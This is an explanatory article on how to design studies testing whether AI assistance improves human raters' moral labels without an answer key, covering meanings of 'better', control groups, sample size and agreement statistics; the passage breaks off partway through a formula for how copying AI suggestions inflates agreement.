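# How to Measure Whether AI Assistance Improves Moral Labels When There Is No Answer Key

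## What a better moral label could mean

A moral label is a person's recorded judgment of a case, such as "acceptable" or "wrong", which developers use to train or test an AI system. Raters, also called annotators, read a short description of what someone did and choose a verdict. Before they decide, a language model can assist them by listing considerations, criticising a draft judgment or recommending an answer. It is hard to establish whether this help makes the labels better, because nobody has a list of correct moral answers to score them against. Researchers have to rely on indirect measures, and what those measures can show depends on what "better" means.

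AI developers and researchers use labels and similar judgments to train models, test them and write rules for them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers then adjust the first model to score well with the second. Careless judgments therefore affect what the finished system aims for. Of the 69 papers on language models' moral competence surveyed in *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026), 52 scored models against a reference standard, ranging from crowd-workers' answers to experts'. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank possible answers to value-laden prompts, and in response it revised parts of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon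 and colleagues, 2026) used criteria that participants wrote to create rubrics for scoring models' answers.

The forms of assistance differ in how strongly they steer a rater toward a verdict. Considerations are reasons bearing on a case, without a recommended verdict. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) prompts a model to reason first about how an act's consequence satisfies a moral precept and then, independently, about how it contradicts the precept. The researchers wrote the prompt to test models, but the output could be given to a rater as considerations on both sides. A critique points out a flaw in an answer, an argument or a draft judgment. A suggestion is a verdict that the assistant states or clearly implies, with or without an argument. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), annotators saw the moral principle that a model had identified in a social-media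 post, ticked "yes" if they agreed, and entered their own answer if they did not.

Some designs fall between these forms. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of moral acceptability from 1 to 5 through an interface in which a model also predicted a score for each case. When a rater's score differed from the prediction by a point or more, the interface asked the rater to confirm it. The model could not overwrite the rating, but a rater who noticed that the interface questioned only some scores could guess that the model had predicted a different one, which makes the question a mild suggestion.

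In an invented study, a developer has 200 short written cases of everyday conflict. Five raters label each case "acceptable" or "wrong" without help, and another five label it after reading an assistant's text, which gives 2,000 labels. In one case, Mira lends her brother Tom 600 dollars, and he promises to repay it by June. In May he asks for more time, and she agrees to wait until Christmas. In August she hears that he has been on holiday, and at a family dinner she tells their parents about the debt. Mira is the narrator, and the raters judge whether she acted acceptably.

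### Why there is no answer key

Suppose three of the unassisted raters answer "acceptable" and two answer "wrong". In arithmetic, that split would mean someone had made a mistake, but here it could have several causes. One rater may think families should be open about money, while another thinks a debt is nobody else's business. One may take "acceptable" to mean "within her rights", while another takes it to mean "decent". A rater may have skimmed past the sentence about Christmas, or may have had no view and picked a label because the form required one.

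*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on 132 publications and ten interviews with people who run or do annotation to sort such causes into five types. These are error (the annotator did not follow the instructions), ambiguity (the instructions leave the answer open), impossibility (the item contains too little information), subjectivity (the answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs) and identity (the wrong kind of annotator did the work, such as an AI system where the task called for human preferences). Different causes need different fixes. Retraining may work for a careless rater, but it will not help when raters have read a vague instruction in two sensible ways. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds raters who have no opinion, or who form one on the spot from whatever the question draws their attention to.

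Most of the evidence on how much disagreement each cause accounts for comes from related tasks. In the toxicity dataset *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers they recognised as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question, and most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites an earlier study of offensive language in which subjectivity was also the main cause, ahead of sloppiness, ambiguity and missing information. Moral verdicts probably involve at least as much difference in values, but these percentages do not apply to them.

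A majority vote is not an answer key for moral questions. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared models with the majority verdict of three annotators on 500 moral items, and called that verdict a "pragmatic comparison point", not moral truth. Snoswell and colleagues argue that above a certain level of complexity, reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems, that different ways of combining their judgments give different results, and that there is no neutral way to choose between these methods. They make an exception for extreme cases, which is useful because some of the 200 cases will have an answer that practically everyone shares. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) says that before researchers train a model on the labels, they should use the pattern of disagreement to find out whether a task has one shared truth or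 several coherent readings.

The question format also requires a rater who finds both labels defensible in Mira's case to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that this kind of forced choice loses information even when raters make no errors.

### Four meanings of "better"

A moral label could be better in one sense if it comes closer to what competent judges would conclude after reflection. The standard source is John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). Rawls defines competent judges by traits that help a person come to know things: normal intelligence, knowledge of the relevant facts, a readiness to look for reasons on both sides and allow for one's own biases, and an imaginative grasp of the interests in conflict. He leaves their moral opinions out of the definition because he uses their judgments to test moral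 principles, and the test would be circular if judges were chosen for holding those principles. A considered judgment is one a competent judge makes with nothing to gain or lose by it, after carefully inquiring into the facts and giving everyone concerned a fair hearing. The judge must feel sure of it, other competent judges must reach the same verdict on similar cases, and it must not come from deliberately applying an ethical theory.

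Rawls's account fits labelling imperfectly. He excludes hypothetical cases, so verdicts on invented vignettes can only approximate considered judgments. On his account, no considered judgment exists where competent judges disagree, and they may disagree about Mira's case. An assistant can supply part of the fair hearing by setting out Tom's side as well as Mira's, but it breaks the last condition if it tells the rater to apply utilitarianism. Reflection also doesn't suit every project. *MoralCLIP* (2025) told its annotators to tag images quickly, on first impressions, because the psychological theory behind the project treats moral judgment as largely automatic, so help that made them stop and think would spoil the data.

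A label can also be better because irrelevant features affect it less. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They altered the texts while keeping the conflict the same, and had four language models judge every version. Surface edits, such as a different location or different weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which was mostly within the models' ordinary variation from run to run. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. These results are for models, and human raters may be more or less steady. For the 200 cases, an assistant could reduce the influence of a narrator's voice by restating the events neutrally. It could also add irrelevant influences, such as the order and fluency of its own sentences.

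A better label could also be one made with a better understanding of the case. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) breaks moral competence into five skills: spotting the morally relevant features, weighing them, saying why they matter, combining them into a verdict, and noticing what information is missing. AI assistance could plausibly help with spotting the features. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), an independent expert reviewed social-media posts in which AI models had found much more moral content than human annotators had, and sided with the AI in most of them. But the researchers had picked posts where the AI found more, so the check could not show what the AI had missed. Detecting moral language is also easier than judging an act. In experiments by Kilov and colleagues, several models outdid non-experts at identifying relevant features in tidy published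 vignettes, but some did significantly worse than people when the relevant features were mixed with irrelevant details.

Better information can improve the reasons for a verdict without changing the verdict itself. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, the strongest models matched the human majority's verdict on 88% to 89% of items, but the principles behind the verdicts matched much less closely. On everyday cases, the overlap between the principles selected by a person and a model averaged 0.35, where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical choices. Between two people, it averaged only 0.42. A study that records only "acceptable" or "wrong" will therefore miss any improvement in the reasons.

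Finally, a label can more faithfully reflect the rater's own values, applied to the case as it stands. This matters most when the labels are supposed to represent a population. Considerations from the assistant may help a rater see what her values imply, but she might instead adopt the assistant's values. Harvey and colleagues cite evidence that people who annotate alongside a language model can adopt its labels even where they would have chosen differently alone.

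A single label can get better in one of these senses and worse in another. For example, a rater named Ana might believe that families should not hide money troubles from one another. Working alone, she would skim past the extension until Christmas and label Mira's act "acceptable". The assistant's text mentions the extension, retells the events without Mira's aggrieved tone, and includes a fluent argument that debts are private and that exposing them humiliates people. After reading it, Ana answers "wrong". She now knows a fact she would have missed, and the narrator's voice sways her less. But if she still thinks the parents ought to know, and the fluent argument changed her answer rather than the extension, then her label is better informed but less faithful to her values. It is unclear whether it is closer to a considered judgment.

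So a study has to say which meaning it is after, and choose measures to suit.

| Meaning of "better" | Measures that speak to it |
|---|---|
| Closer to considered judgments | Reference panels, meaning experts or deliberating citizens who judge without the assistant; comparison of unassisted, assisted and expert raters |
| Less affected by irrelevant features | The same case with one irrelevant detail changed; reversed-advice tests, which pick at random the verdict that the assistant argues for |
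| Better informed about the case | Planted flaws, meaning defects that the researcher puts into the material on purpose; questions about the facts of the case |
| More faithful to the rater's own values | The rater's label for the same case on a later occasion; comparison with values that the rater stated beforehand; reversed-advice tests |

The table has no row for agreement between raters, because five raters will tend to agree whether they all noticed the extension or all gave in to the same argument.

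### Reliability, validity and the need for several measures

In measurement theory, a procedure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its users intend it to measure. If five raters always side with the narrator, their labels will be very reliable but will only show who is telling the story. For moral labels, what users intend to measure has to be one of the four meanings above, so a label can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another.

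*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. In 1934 data on schoolchildren that the paper cites, classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.) The shared method explained far more of the agreement than the shared trait did.

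A measure has convergent validity when it agrees with different methods of measuring the same thing, and discriminant validity when it doesn't correlate strongly with things it should be independent of. Harvey and colleagues give an example of poor discriminant validity in widely used language-understanding datasets. A model could predict which annotator had produced an example, so the data captured the annotators' habits as well as language skill. In the study of 200 cases, the five assisted raters all read the same text, and their labels may match for that reason alone. Agreement with a panel that never saw the text would be evidence of convergent validity. Evidence of discriminant validity would be that the labels don't vary with the length of the assistant's paragraphs or with which consideration it put first.

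Every available measure has a weakness. A panel can share the assistant's biases, planted flaws cover only the defects a researcher thought of, and a rater asked twice may remember her earlier answer. But remembering an answer doesn't help a rater find a planted flaw, and a panel's biases don't make her answers more consistent. If assistance improves results on all three measures, several unrelated errors would have to coincide for the improvement to be illusory. This evidence is never conclusive, because independence between methods is a matter of degree, as Campbell and Fiske stress.

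### If there is no moral truth

A sceptic may argue that if there are no moral truths, no label is more correct than another, so assistance can change labels but not improve them.

Rawls answers that the objectivity of ethics depends on whether there is a reasonable method for testing moral rules and decisions, not on whether special moral entities exist or what causes people's judgments. Snoswell and colleagues take a similar view of AI models. They ask for verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons, consistency across morally similar cases, and mistakes that are reasonable, rather than a match with the truth. A researcher could ask the same of raters.

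A more modest reply, which needs no theory of objectivity, is that inattention, misreading and framing effects (changes of verdict that come from the wording alone) are defects on almost any view of ethics. If moral judgments only express attitudes, then when Ana misses the extension, her label expresses an attitude to a different story, one in which Tom simply broke his promise. If right and wrong are instead relative to a culture or a person, and a rater calls the act acceptable when Mira narrates it but wrong when Tom narrates the same facts, we can't tell from her labels what her standards imply.

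The reply is weakest on framing, because people can dispute what counts as the same facts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat point of view as a cue to the social situation. A human reader might likewise hear remorse or spite in how Mira tells her story, and remorse is arguably relevant. It is therefore harder to defend treating the narrator's voice as irrelevant than the weather. The reply also covers only defects. Two raters might read every sentence, discount the tone, think it over and still disagree about whether the parents should have known. If an assistant persuades one of them to adopt the other's view, the sceptic can fairly ask why that counts as an improvement.

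## Designing the comparison between assisted and unassisted raters

The study has to separate the effect of the assistant's text from anything else that could make assisted and unassisted labels differ, whichever meaning of "better" the researcher chooses. For example, the labels may come from different people, or one set of raters may have spent longer on each case or seen it before.

### Different raters, or the same raters twice

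The simplest design randomly assigns each rater to one condition, so nobody carries habits from assisted work into unassisted work. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) used this design in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, at the scale of the invented study, though not with moral labels. Crowdworkers tagged 200 excerpts from community conversations about vaccines with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism", and five people labelled each excerpt in each condition. The control group worked alone. The other three groups saw tags suggested by a language model, one as a plain list, one as a list marked as coming from AI, and one as answers already highlighted in the form.

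The drawback of this design is that differences in raters' strictness can distort the comparison. Suppose, hypothetically, that raters' personal rates of answering "wrong" have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If five people label all 200 cases alone and another five label them all with help, the comparison has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 6 points from the choice of people alone. Adding cases does not reduce this error. If 50 people per condition label 20 cases each, the number of labels stays the same and the error falls to 2 points.

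Comparing each rater's labels before and after AI assistance avoids the problem of differences between raters. But a rater's second label may differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the assistance. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people about two trolley dilemmas, in which someone can save five lives by sacrificing one. Each participant then read a ChatGPT argument against their answer and judged again; 32% reversed their judgment in one dilemma and 37% in the other. No group judged twice without a counterargument, so we can't tell how many would have reversed anyway.

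Some of Tamura's participants would probably have changed their answers without help. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people rate six dilemmas of the same family twice, six to eight days apart, with no help in between. They found that 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. It would be wrong to subtract that 14% from Tamura's figures, because the studies differed in several ways. Tamura's participants gave both answers in one session, and the experimenter's reminder of their first answer probably made them steadier. On the other hand, Tamura's six-point scale had no neutral midpoint, so a single step could count as a reversal.

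Second judgments can also drift in one direction. Cellini, Lotto and colleagues (2017), in *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, gave 60 people comparable sets of dilemmas at nine in the morning and five in the afternoon. On average, participants rated sacrificing one person to save several as less acceptable in the afternoon, whether or not they had napped. In everyday situations, they became more willing to choose a moral violation such as lying. A researcher who had shown everyone an AI text at noon could easily have attributed both shifts to the text.

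A compromise is for each rater to label some cases with help and other cases without. This controls for differences in how strict raters are, and no rater has to label the same case twice. However, a rater may learn what to look for from the considerations she reads on one case and apply it to a later case she labels without help, which would make the help look less useful than it is. The value of help may also change with practice.

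### Control groups

A group that labels each case once without help supplies the baseline. A second-look control group labels each case twice, with no AI text either time, to measure how much labels change through time and repetition alone. In the moral dataset by Park and colleagues, for example, annotators were asked to reconfirm 5,284 ratings and changed 366 (6.9%). They were asked only about ratings that differed from the model's, so that percentage mixes ordinary second thoughts with any influence from the model. Asking the same question about a random sample of ratings, whatever the model had predicted, would have given a baseline.

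With two labels from each group, the researcher can compute a difference-in-differences estimate:

effect of help = (assisted second label − assisted first label) − (control second label − control first label)

Suppose 40% of the assisted group's first labels and 52% of their second labels are "wrong", while the second-look control group goes from 41% to 45%. The estimate is then 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points, whereas a before-and-after study would have reported 12. This estimate assumes that, without the text, the assisted group's labels would have shifted as much as the control group's did. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable.

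Changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so the researcher should make the same calculation for the share of labels that changed at all. The assisted group's 12-point shift might consist of 20% of labels moving to "wrong" and 8% moving to "acceptable", so 28% changed. If 8% and 4% of the control group's labels moved in those directions, 12% changed, and the text accounts for 16 points of switching. Neither the average shift nor the amount of switching shows that the labels improved. To test that, the researcher has to apply the formula to a measure of quality, such as the share of planted flaws that raters catch.

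With random assignment, a researcher could also ignore the first labels and compare only the second ones. Subtracting the first label makes the estimate more precise only if first and second labels correlate above 0.5. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found an average correlation of 0.66 for their seven-point ratings, which would cut the variance by about a third, but labels with only two options may be less stable. A larger worry is that giving a first label can commit people to a position. Raters who have just called Mira's act "acceptable" may resist a good argument that would have persuaded them if they had read it first. If the developer plans to show the text from the start, the study needs a group that sees it before giving any label.

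A further control group reads a neutral text as long as the considerations, because assistance can lengthen the time raters spend on a case. In the main experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, unassisted annotators spent 54 seconds on an excerpt and those with GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds, although an extra question about the suggestions accounts for part of the difference. If the neutral text restates the facts of Mira's case, raters may notice the extension until Christmas, and the comparison then measures what the considerations add beyond a careful rereading. A text on an unrelated subject controls only for reading time and may tire or distract raters.

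The researcher should also have the assistant label every case alone, in a separate run so that its verdict doesn't alter the text raters see. If assisted raters only reproduce those labels, they add nothing to what the assistant produces alone. Testing whether AI authorship matters would require another control, in which raters see the same argument presented as a person's. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked this control. A developer who only wants to know whether the text helps doesn't need it.

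Finally, the study has to assign AI assistance rather than just offer it. In the pilot *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), the researchers told everyone to consider stakeholders, counterarguments, risks and other perspectives. They prohibited AI in one group and made it optional in the other. In the optional group, one participant reported using AI, six reported not using it and three did not answer. The comparison was therefore largely between two groups working without AI.

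### What reflection does without an assistant

Reading a text might change raters' labels simply because it makes them pause. The evidence on this is mixed, and most of it concerns life-and-death dilemmas, which are unlike everyday conflicts.

In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, people chose to sacrifice one life for several in 48.6% of dilemmas under time pressure and 45.3% when they had to wait. The difference was not significant, with more than 500 people in each group. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, that share fell from 52.9% when people answered intuitively to 43.7% after they deliberated and 37.0% after group discussion. The same people gave all three judgments, so part of the fall may come from repetition.

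Asking people to think about specific features is closer to showing them an assistant's considerations. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked participants when someone may jump a queue. Half rated how much each person involved would gain or lose, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same, before giving verdicts. The other half gave verdicts first. The order made no significant difference in any of 25 scenarios. Awad and colleagues conjecture that people had already made this evaluation on their own. But the 301 participants were split over three settings and two orders, leaving about 50 in each group, too few to detect a 15-point difference reliably. The questions also contained no facts or arguments that a participant might have missed.

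Studies in this area often change two things at once. In the second experiment of *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, with 508 participants, one group had to wait before deciding whether to punish someone and was also encouraged to deliberate. The other group had neither the wait nor the encouragement, so the design cannot separate their effects. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), 217 students discussed moral questions in groups of three. The control groups had three people, while the others had two people and an AI that was either supportive or contrarian, so adding the AI also meant removing a person. The researchers assigned whole groups at random, which is necessary when participants talk to one another.

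Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared the influence of AI verdicts given with and without reasons. They assigned 165 people to four conditions. Some judged dilemmas alone. Others sat with six actors posing as fellow participants and answered after four of them. The rest answered after a supposed AI that gave either only its verdicts or its verdicts with a sentence or two of justification. The AI's answers were recorded, so everyone in a condition heard the same words. People conformed most to the human majority, slightly less to the AI with reasons, and least to the AI without them. This is a reason for labelling studies to test considerations and suggestions in separate groups.

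### Choosing the cases

The 200 cases should include both clear and contested ones. Almost everyone already gives the same answer on a clear case, so assistance has little room to improve the verdict, but the assistant can still talk raters out of the obvious answer with a bad argument. A study that used only contested cases would miss this harm. Contested cases leave more room for verdicts to change, but it is harder to tell whether those changes are improvements.

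To get a mix of clear and contested cases, the researcher can run a pilot in which separate raters label a larger pool without help, then group the cases by how much those raters agree and draw at random from each group. If contested cases make up 40% of the sample but 10% of the developer's real workload, the researcher needs to reweight the overall result. The pilot labels should not also serve as the unassisted baseline, because some cases look clear in the pilot only by chance. If 70% of people would call a case "acceptable", five pilot raters will all give it the same label about 17% of the time. New raters will disagree more about such cases, and a study that compared assisted labels with the pilot labels would wrongly attribute the added disagreement to the assistant.

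Nobody should see the assistant's output before the sample is final. People who have read it may favour cases where the assistant did well, or cases they find interesting because it disagrees with people, as in the *Beyond Human Judgment* check described earlier. Software can introduce the same bias. The interface that Park and colleagues used prompted annotators to write another scenario for the same image if their ratings came close to the model's prediction. The model therefore influenced which cases entered the dataset, and the researchers say they can't rule out that their choice of model had an effect.

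### What to record, and what to fix in advance

Each rater should record her confidence and a reason along with her first label, before she sees any help, and again afterwards. In the study by Tamura and colleagues, people were more likely to reverse their judgment if they found a dilemma harder and, in one of the two dilemmas, if they were less confident. General trust in AI did not predict reversals. Confidence afterwards is weak evidence of quality. Schroeder and colleagues' assisted annotators reported more confidence than the control group but did no better on questions that checked basic understanding. The reasons can show why a label changed. If Ana writes "I missed that Mira had agreed to wait", the text supplied a fact, whereas "debts are private" suggests that she adopted its argument. Every group has to write reasons, because doing so is itself a form of reflection.

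Recording how long raters spend on each case helps identify those who aren't reading. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) suggests this for people who rate summaries. It also recommends practice trials, so that raters don't change their technique partway through, with feedback that compares each rating with an expert's. For moral labels, that feedback would teach raters the expert's morals. Practice can instead cover how to fill in the form and questions of fact, such as what date Mira agreed to.

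Before collecting data, the researcher should write down the main measure, the rules for excluding people, and the result that would count as success. Choosing one main measure matters because eight independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 34% chance of producing at least one. Preregistration (publicly filing the plan in advance) also exposes failed predictions. Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that suggestions would speed annotators up, and had to report that they did not. One possible rule is to adopt the assistant if the share of planted flaws that raters catch rises by at least 10 percentage points and their labels on clear cases get worse by no more than 2 points.

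Excluding people who fail a test on the advice can remove different kinds of people from different groups, which undoes the random assignment. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) analysed only people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The rule was preregistered, but that does not remove the risk. Using an attention check before any help appears avoids it. Two-session designs also lose people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 participants and ended with 288 after dropouts and failed attention checks.

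### How many ratings are enough

Five ratings of one case are worth less than five ratings of five different cases, because something about the case pushes them all the same way. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how much. It is the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between cases. With m ratings per case, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of ratings by it gives the number of independent ratings that would carry the same information about an overall average. The formula works for any kind of cluster. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) applies it to human labels in clusters of 48 items about the same medical question. Tamura and colleagues applied it to two judgments per person, where a ρ of 0.227 made 260 judgments worth about 212.

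In the invented study, each condition has 1,000 ratings, five per case. If ρ is 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, and the ratings are worth 1,000 / 2.6, or about 385 independent ones. If ρ is 0.7, the design effect is 3.8 and they are worth about 263. When about half the labels are "wrong", the 95% margin of error on that share is 5 percentage points in one case and 6 in the other, where 1,000 independent ratings would give 3. Extra cases help much more than extra raters per case:

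| Ratings in one condition | Worth at ρ = 0.4 | Worth at ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 cases × 5 raters | 385 | 263 |
| 200 cases × 10 raters | 435 | 274 |
| 400 cases × 5 raters | 769 | 526 |

The number of raters needed per item depends on what is being measured. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between AI models on safety and offensiveness labels. On two of three datasets, measures that compare the whole spread of answers needed the fewest ratings in total when each item had 40 to 100 ratings. A researcher who wants to know whether assistance narrows the range of opinion on each case therefore needs more than five raters per case. Five can be enough to show that raters agree more than chance would produce, which is a much easier question than whether assistance improves their labels.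 The power analysis in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that 200 dialogues with five raters each could detect a ρ as low as 0.06.

Showing raters the same AI text can raise ρ. If the assistant's text about Mira happens to contain a strong argument against her, all five assisted raters may move toward "wrong" together. ρ could then be 0.4 without assistance and 0.7 with it, in which case the same 1,000 ratings would carry about a third less information in the assisted condition. A researcher should estimate ρ separately for each condition. Generating several texts per case and assigning them to raters at random would also show how much the result depends on any one text.

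Comparing the two conditions takes a different calculation, because raters in both label the same 200 cases. If two of five unassisted raters and four of five assisted raters call Mira's act "wrong", the difference for that case is 0.4. Subtracting removes the effect of how bad the act seems to both groups. The researcher computes this difference for every case and divides the standard deviation of the 200 differences by √200 to get the standard error. If the standard deviation were 0.32, a figure invented for this example, the margin of error would be about 4.4 points. Treating the conditions as two unrelated samples, each equivalent to 385 independent ratings, would give about 7.1 points and could hide a real effect.

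The case-by-case calculation still ignores that one rater labels many cases, so it makes results look more certain than they are. Pandita and colleagues found this effect when they resampled their data with and without keeping track of who gave each rating. In one comparison, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real one) was 0.045 when they kept track of raters and 0.019 when they did not. In another, where the same people labelled batches of 20 comments, a difference that seemed detectable with 500 ratings when they ignored who gave them needed 2,500 when they kept track.

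A mixed-effects model handles raters and cases together. For rater i and case j, it can take this form:

log-odds of "wrong" = α + β × help + rᵢ + cⱼ + dⱼ × help

Here help is 1 if the rater saw the assistant's text and 0 if not, rᵢ is how strict the rater is, and cⱼ is how readily people condemn the act in that case. The average effect of help is β, and dⱼ is how much the effect in that case differs from β. If raters label each case twice, another term for the second look accounts for practice and second thoughts. Cellini and colleagues also included effects for participants and dilemmas when they analysed their two sessions. No model can make up for having too few raters, though. With only five in each condition, the variation among raters has to be estimated from ten people, which makes the estimate of β more uncertain.

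## Agreement between raters and why assistance inflates it

Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same case the same label. It needs no answer key, so it is an obvious first measure for the 200 cases. Researchers care about agreement because, as Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) explain in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, when people who work independently describe the same material in the same way, their descriptions probably reflect the material more than their own quirks. Assisted raters aren't independent, because they have all read the same AI text.

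### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement, P_o, is the share of cases on which two raters chose the same label. With more than two raters, a researcher averages it over all pairs. Three of the five unassisted raters called Mira's act "acceptable" and two called it "wrong". Of the ten possible pairs, three match on "acceptable" and one on "wrong", so agreement on her case is 40%.

Raters also match by luck. Two people who tossed a coin for every case would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters:

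κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, using each label as often as she actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how often two labels for the same case differ, and D_e is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole study would differ. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits a design in which 50 people each label 20 cases.

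The table shows two invented sets of results for a pair of raters and 200 cases.

| | Balanced labels | Mostly "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "acceptable" | 70 | 130 |
| Both say "wrong" | 70 | 10 |
| Only the first says "wrong" | 30 | 30 |
| Only the second says "wrong" | 30 | 30 |
| Percent agreement | 70% | 70% |
| P_e | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Alpha | 0.40 | 0.06 |

With balanced labels, each rater uses each label 100 times, so P_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. Alpha is 1 − 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.40.

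### Rare labels and the adjusted kappa

In the right-hand column, each rater answers "acceptable" on 160 of the 200 cases. If they gave those answers at random, they would match on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so matching on 70% gives a kappa of only 0.06. This is the prevalence problem. When one label is much more common than the other, raters can agree often and still have a low kappa. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) has a small example in which two people match on six of ten items and alpha is 0.095. The problem affects any comparison of assisted and unassisted raters, because an assistant that makes "acceptable" more common can lower kappa even if raters match on as many cases as before.

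Kappa can be zero even when raters agree on almost every item. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked samples from an automated analysis of social-media comments about AI harms, and kappa was 0.000 in subsets where one annotator chose the more common label every time. When one rater always gives the same label, the two raters agree exactly as often as expected by chance (P_e), so the numerator of kappa is zero.

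The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, fixes P_e at 1/k for k labels, whatever the raters did. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) sets out the general formula, which for two labels reduces to

PABAK = 2P_o − 1

PABAK is 0.40 for both columns of the table. With two labels, it is percent agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information.

*Beyond Human Judgment* reports PABAK for three collections of text in which annotators marked which moral foundations each text expressed. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Spotting moral language is a different task from judging an act, but the three collections together hold more than 250,000 annotations.

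| Collection | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Reddit comments | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| News articles | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Trained annotators labelled the tweets and Reddit comments, while crowdworkers labelled the news, which may explain part of the gap. The rarity of a label probably matters too, because annotators who almost never apply it will agree on almost every comment. In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) report that a majority of annotators saw care in 2,032 of 16,123 comments and sanctity, which the paper calls purity, in 323.

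The original tweet data show that PABAK can be high even when annotators mostly disagree about which tweets express a moral value. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) reports a PABAK for loyalty of 0.87 in tweets about Black Lives Matter and 0.90 in tweets that another team had collected for research on hate speech. The corresponding kappas were 0.64 and 0.11. Annotators tended to mark the same tweets in the first set and mostly different ones in the second, where a majority saw loyalty in only 47 of 4,961 tweets. For fairness, which a majority saw in ten of the hate-speech tweets, PABAK was 0.94 and kappa was 0.03.

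A low kappa can be a real warning even when raters agree on most items. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives an example with 100 items in which two raters each use the rare label five times, but never on the same item. They agree on 90% of items and PABAK is 0.80, while kappa is −0.05. If the rare label is "wrong" and the developer wants to find wrongful acts, the 90% agreement is misleading because the raters never agree that a particular act is wrong.

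*Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* (2009), a study of medical records, recommends publishing kappa with the label frequencies, the agreement on each label and the raw counts. In the right-hand column of the invented results, 81% of "acceptable" labels match the other rater's label, but only 25% of "wrong" labels do.

### How copying raises agreement

Suppose an assistant gives two raters the same suggestion. Each rater independently copies it with probability c, and otherwise labels the case as she would have alone. Let a be the probability that two unassisted raters agree, and m the probability that an unassisted label matches the suggestion.

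- Both raters copy with probability c², and then they always agree.
- Exactly one copies with probability 2c(1 − c), and then they agree with probability m.
- Neither copies with probability (1 − c)², and then they agree with probability a.

Adding these up gives

agreement = c² + 2c(1 − c)m + (1 − c)²a

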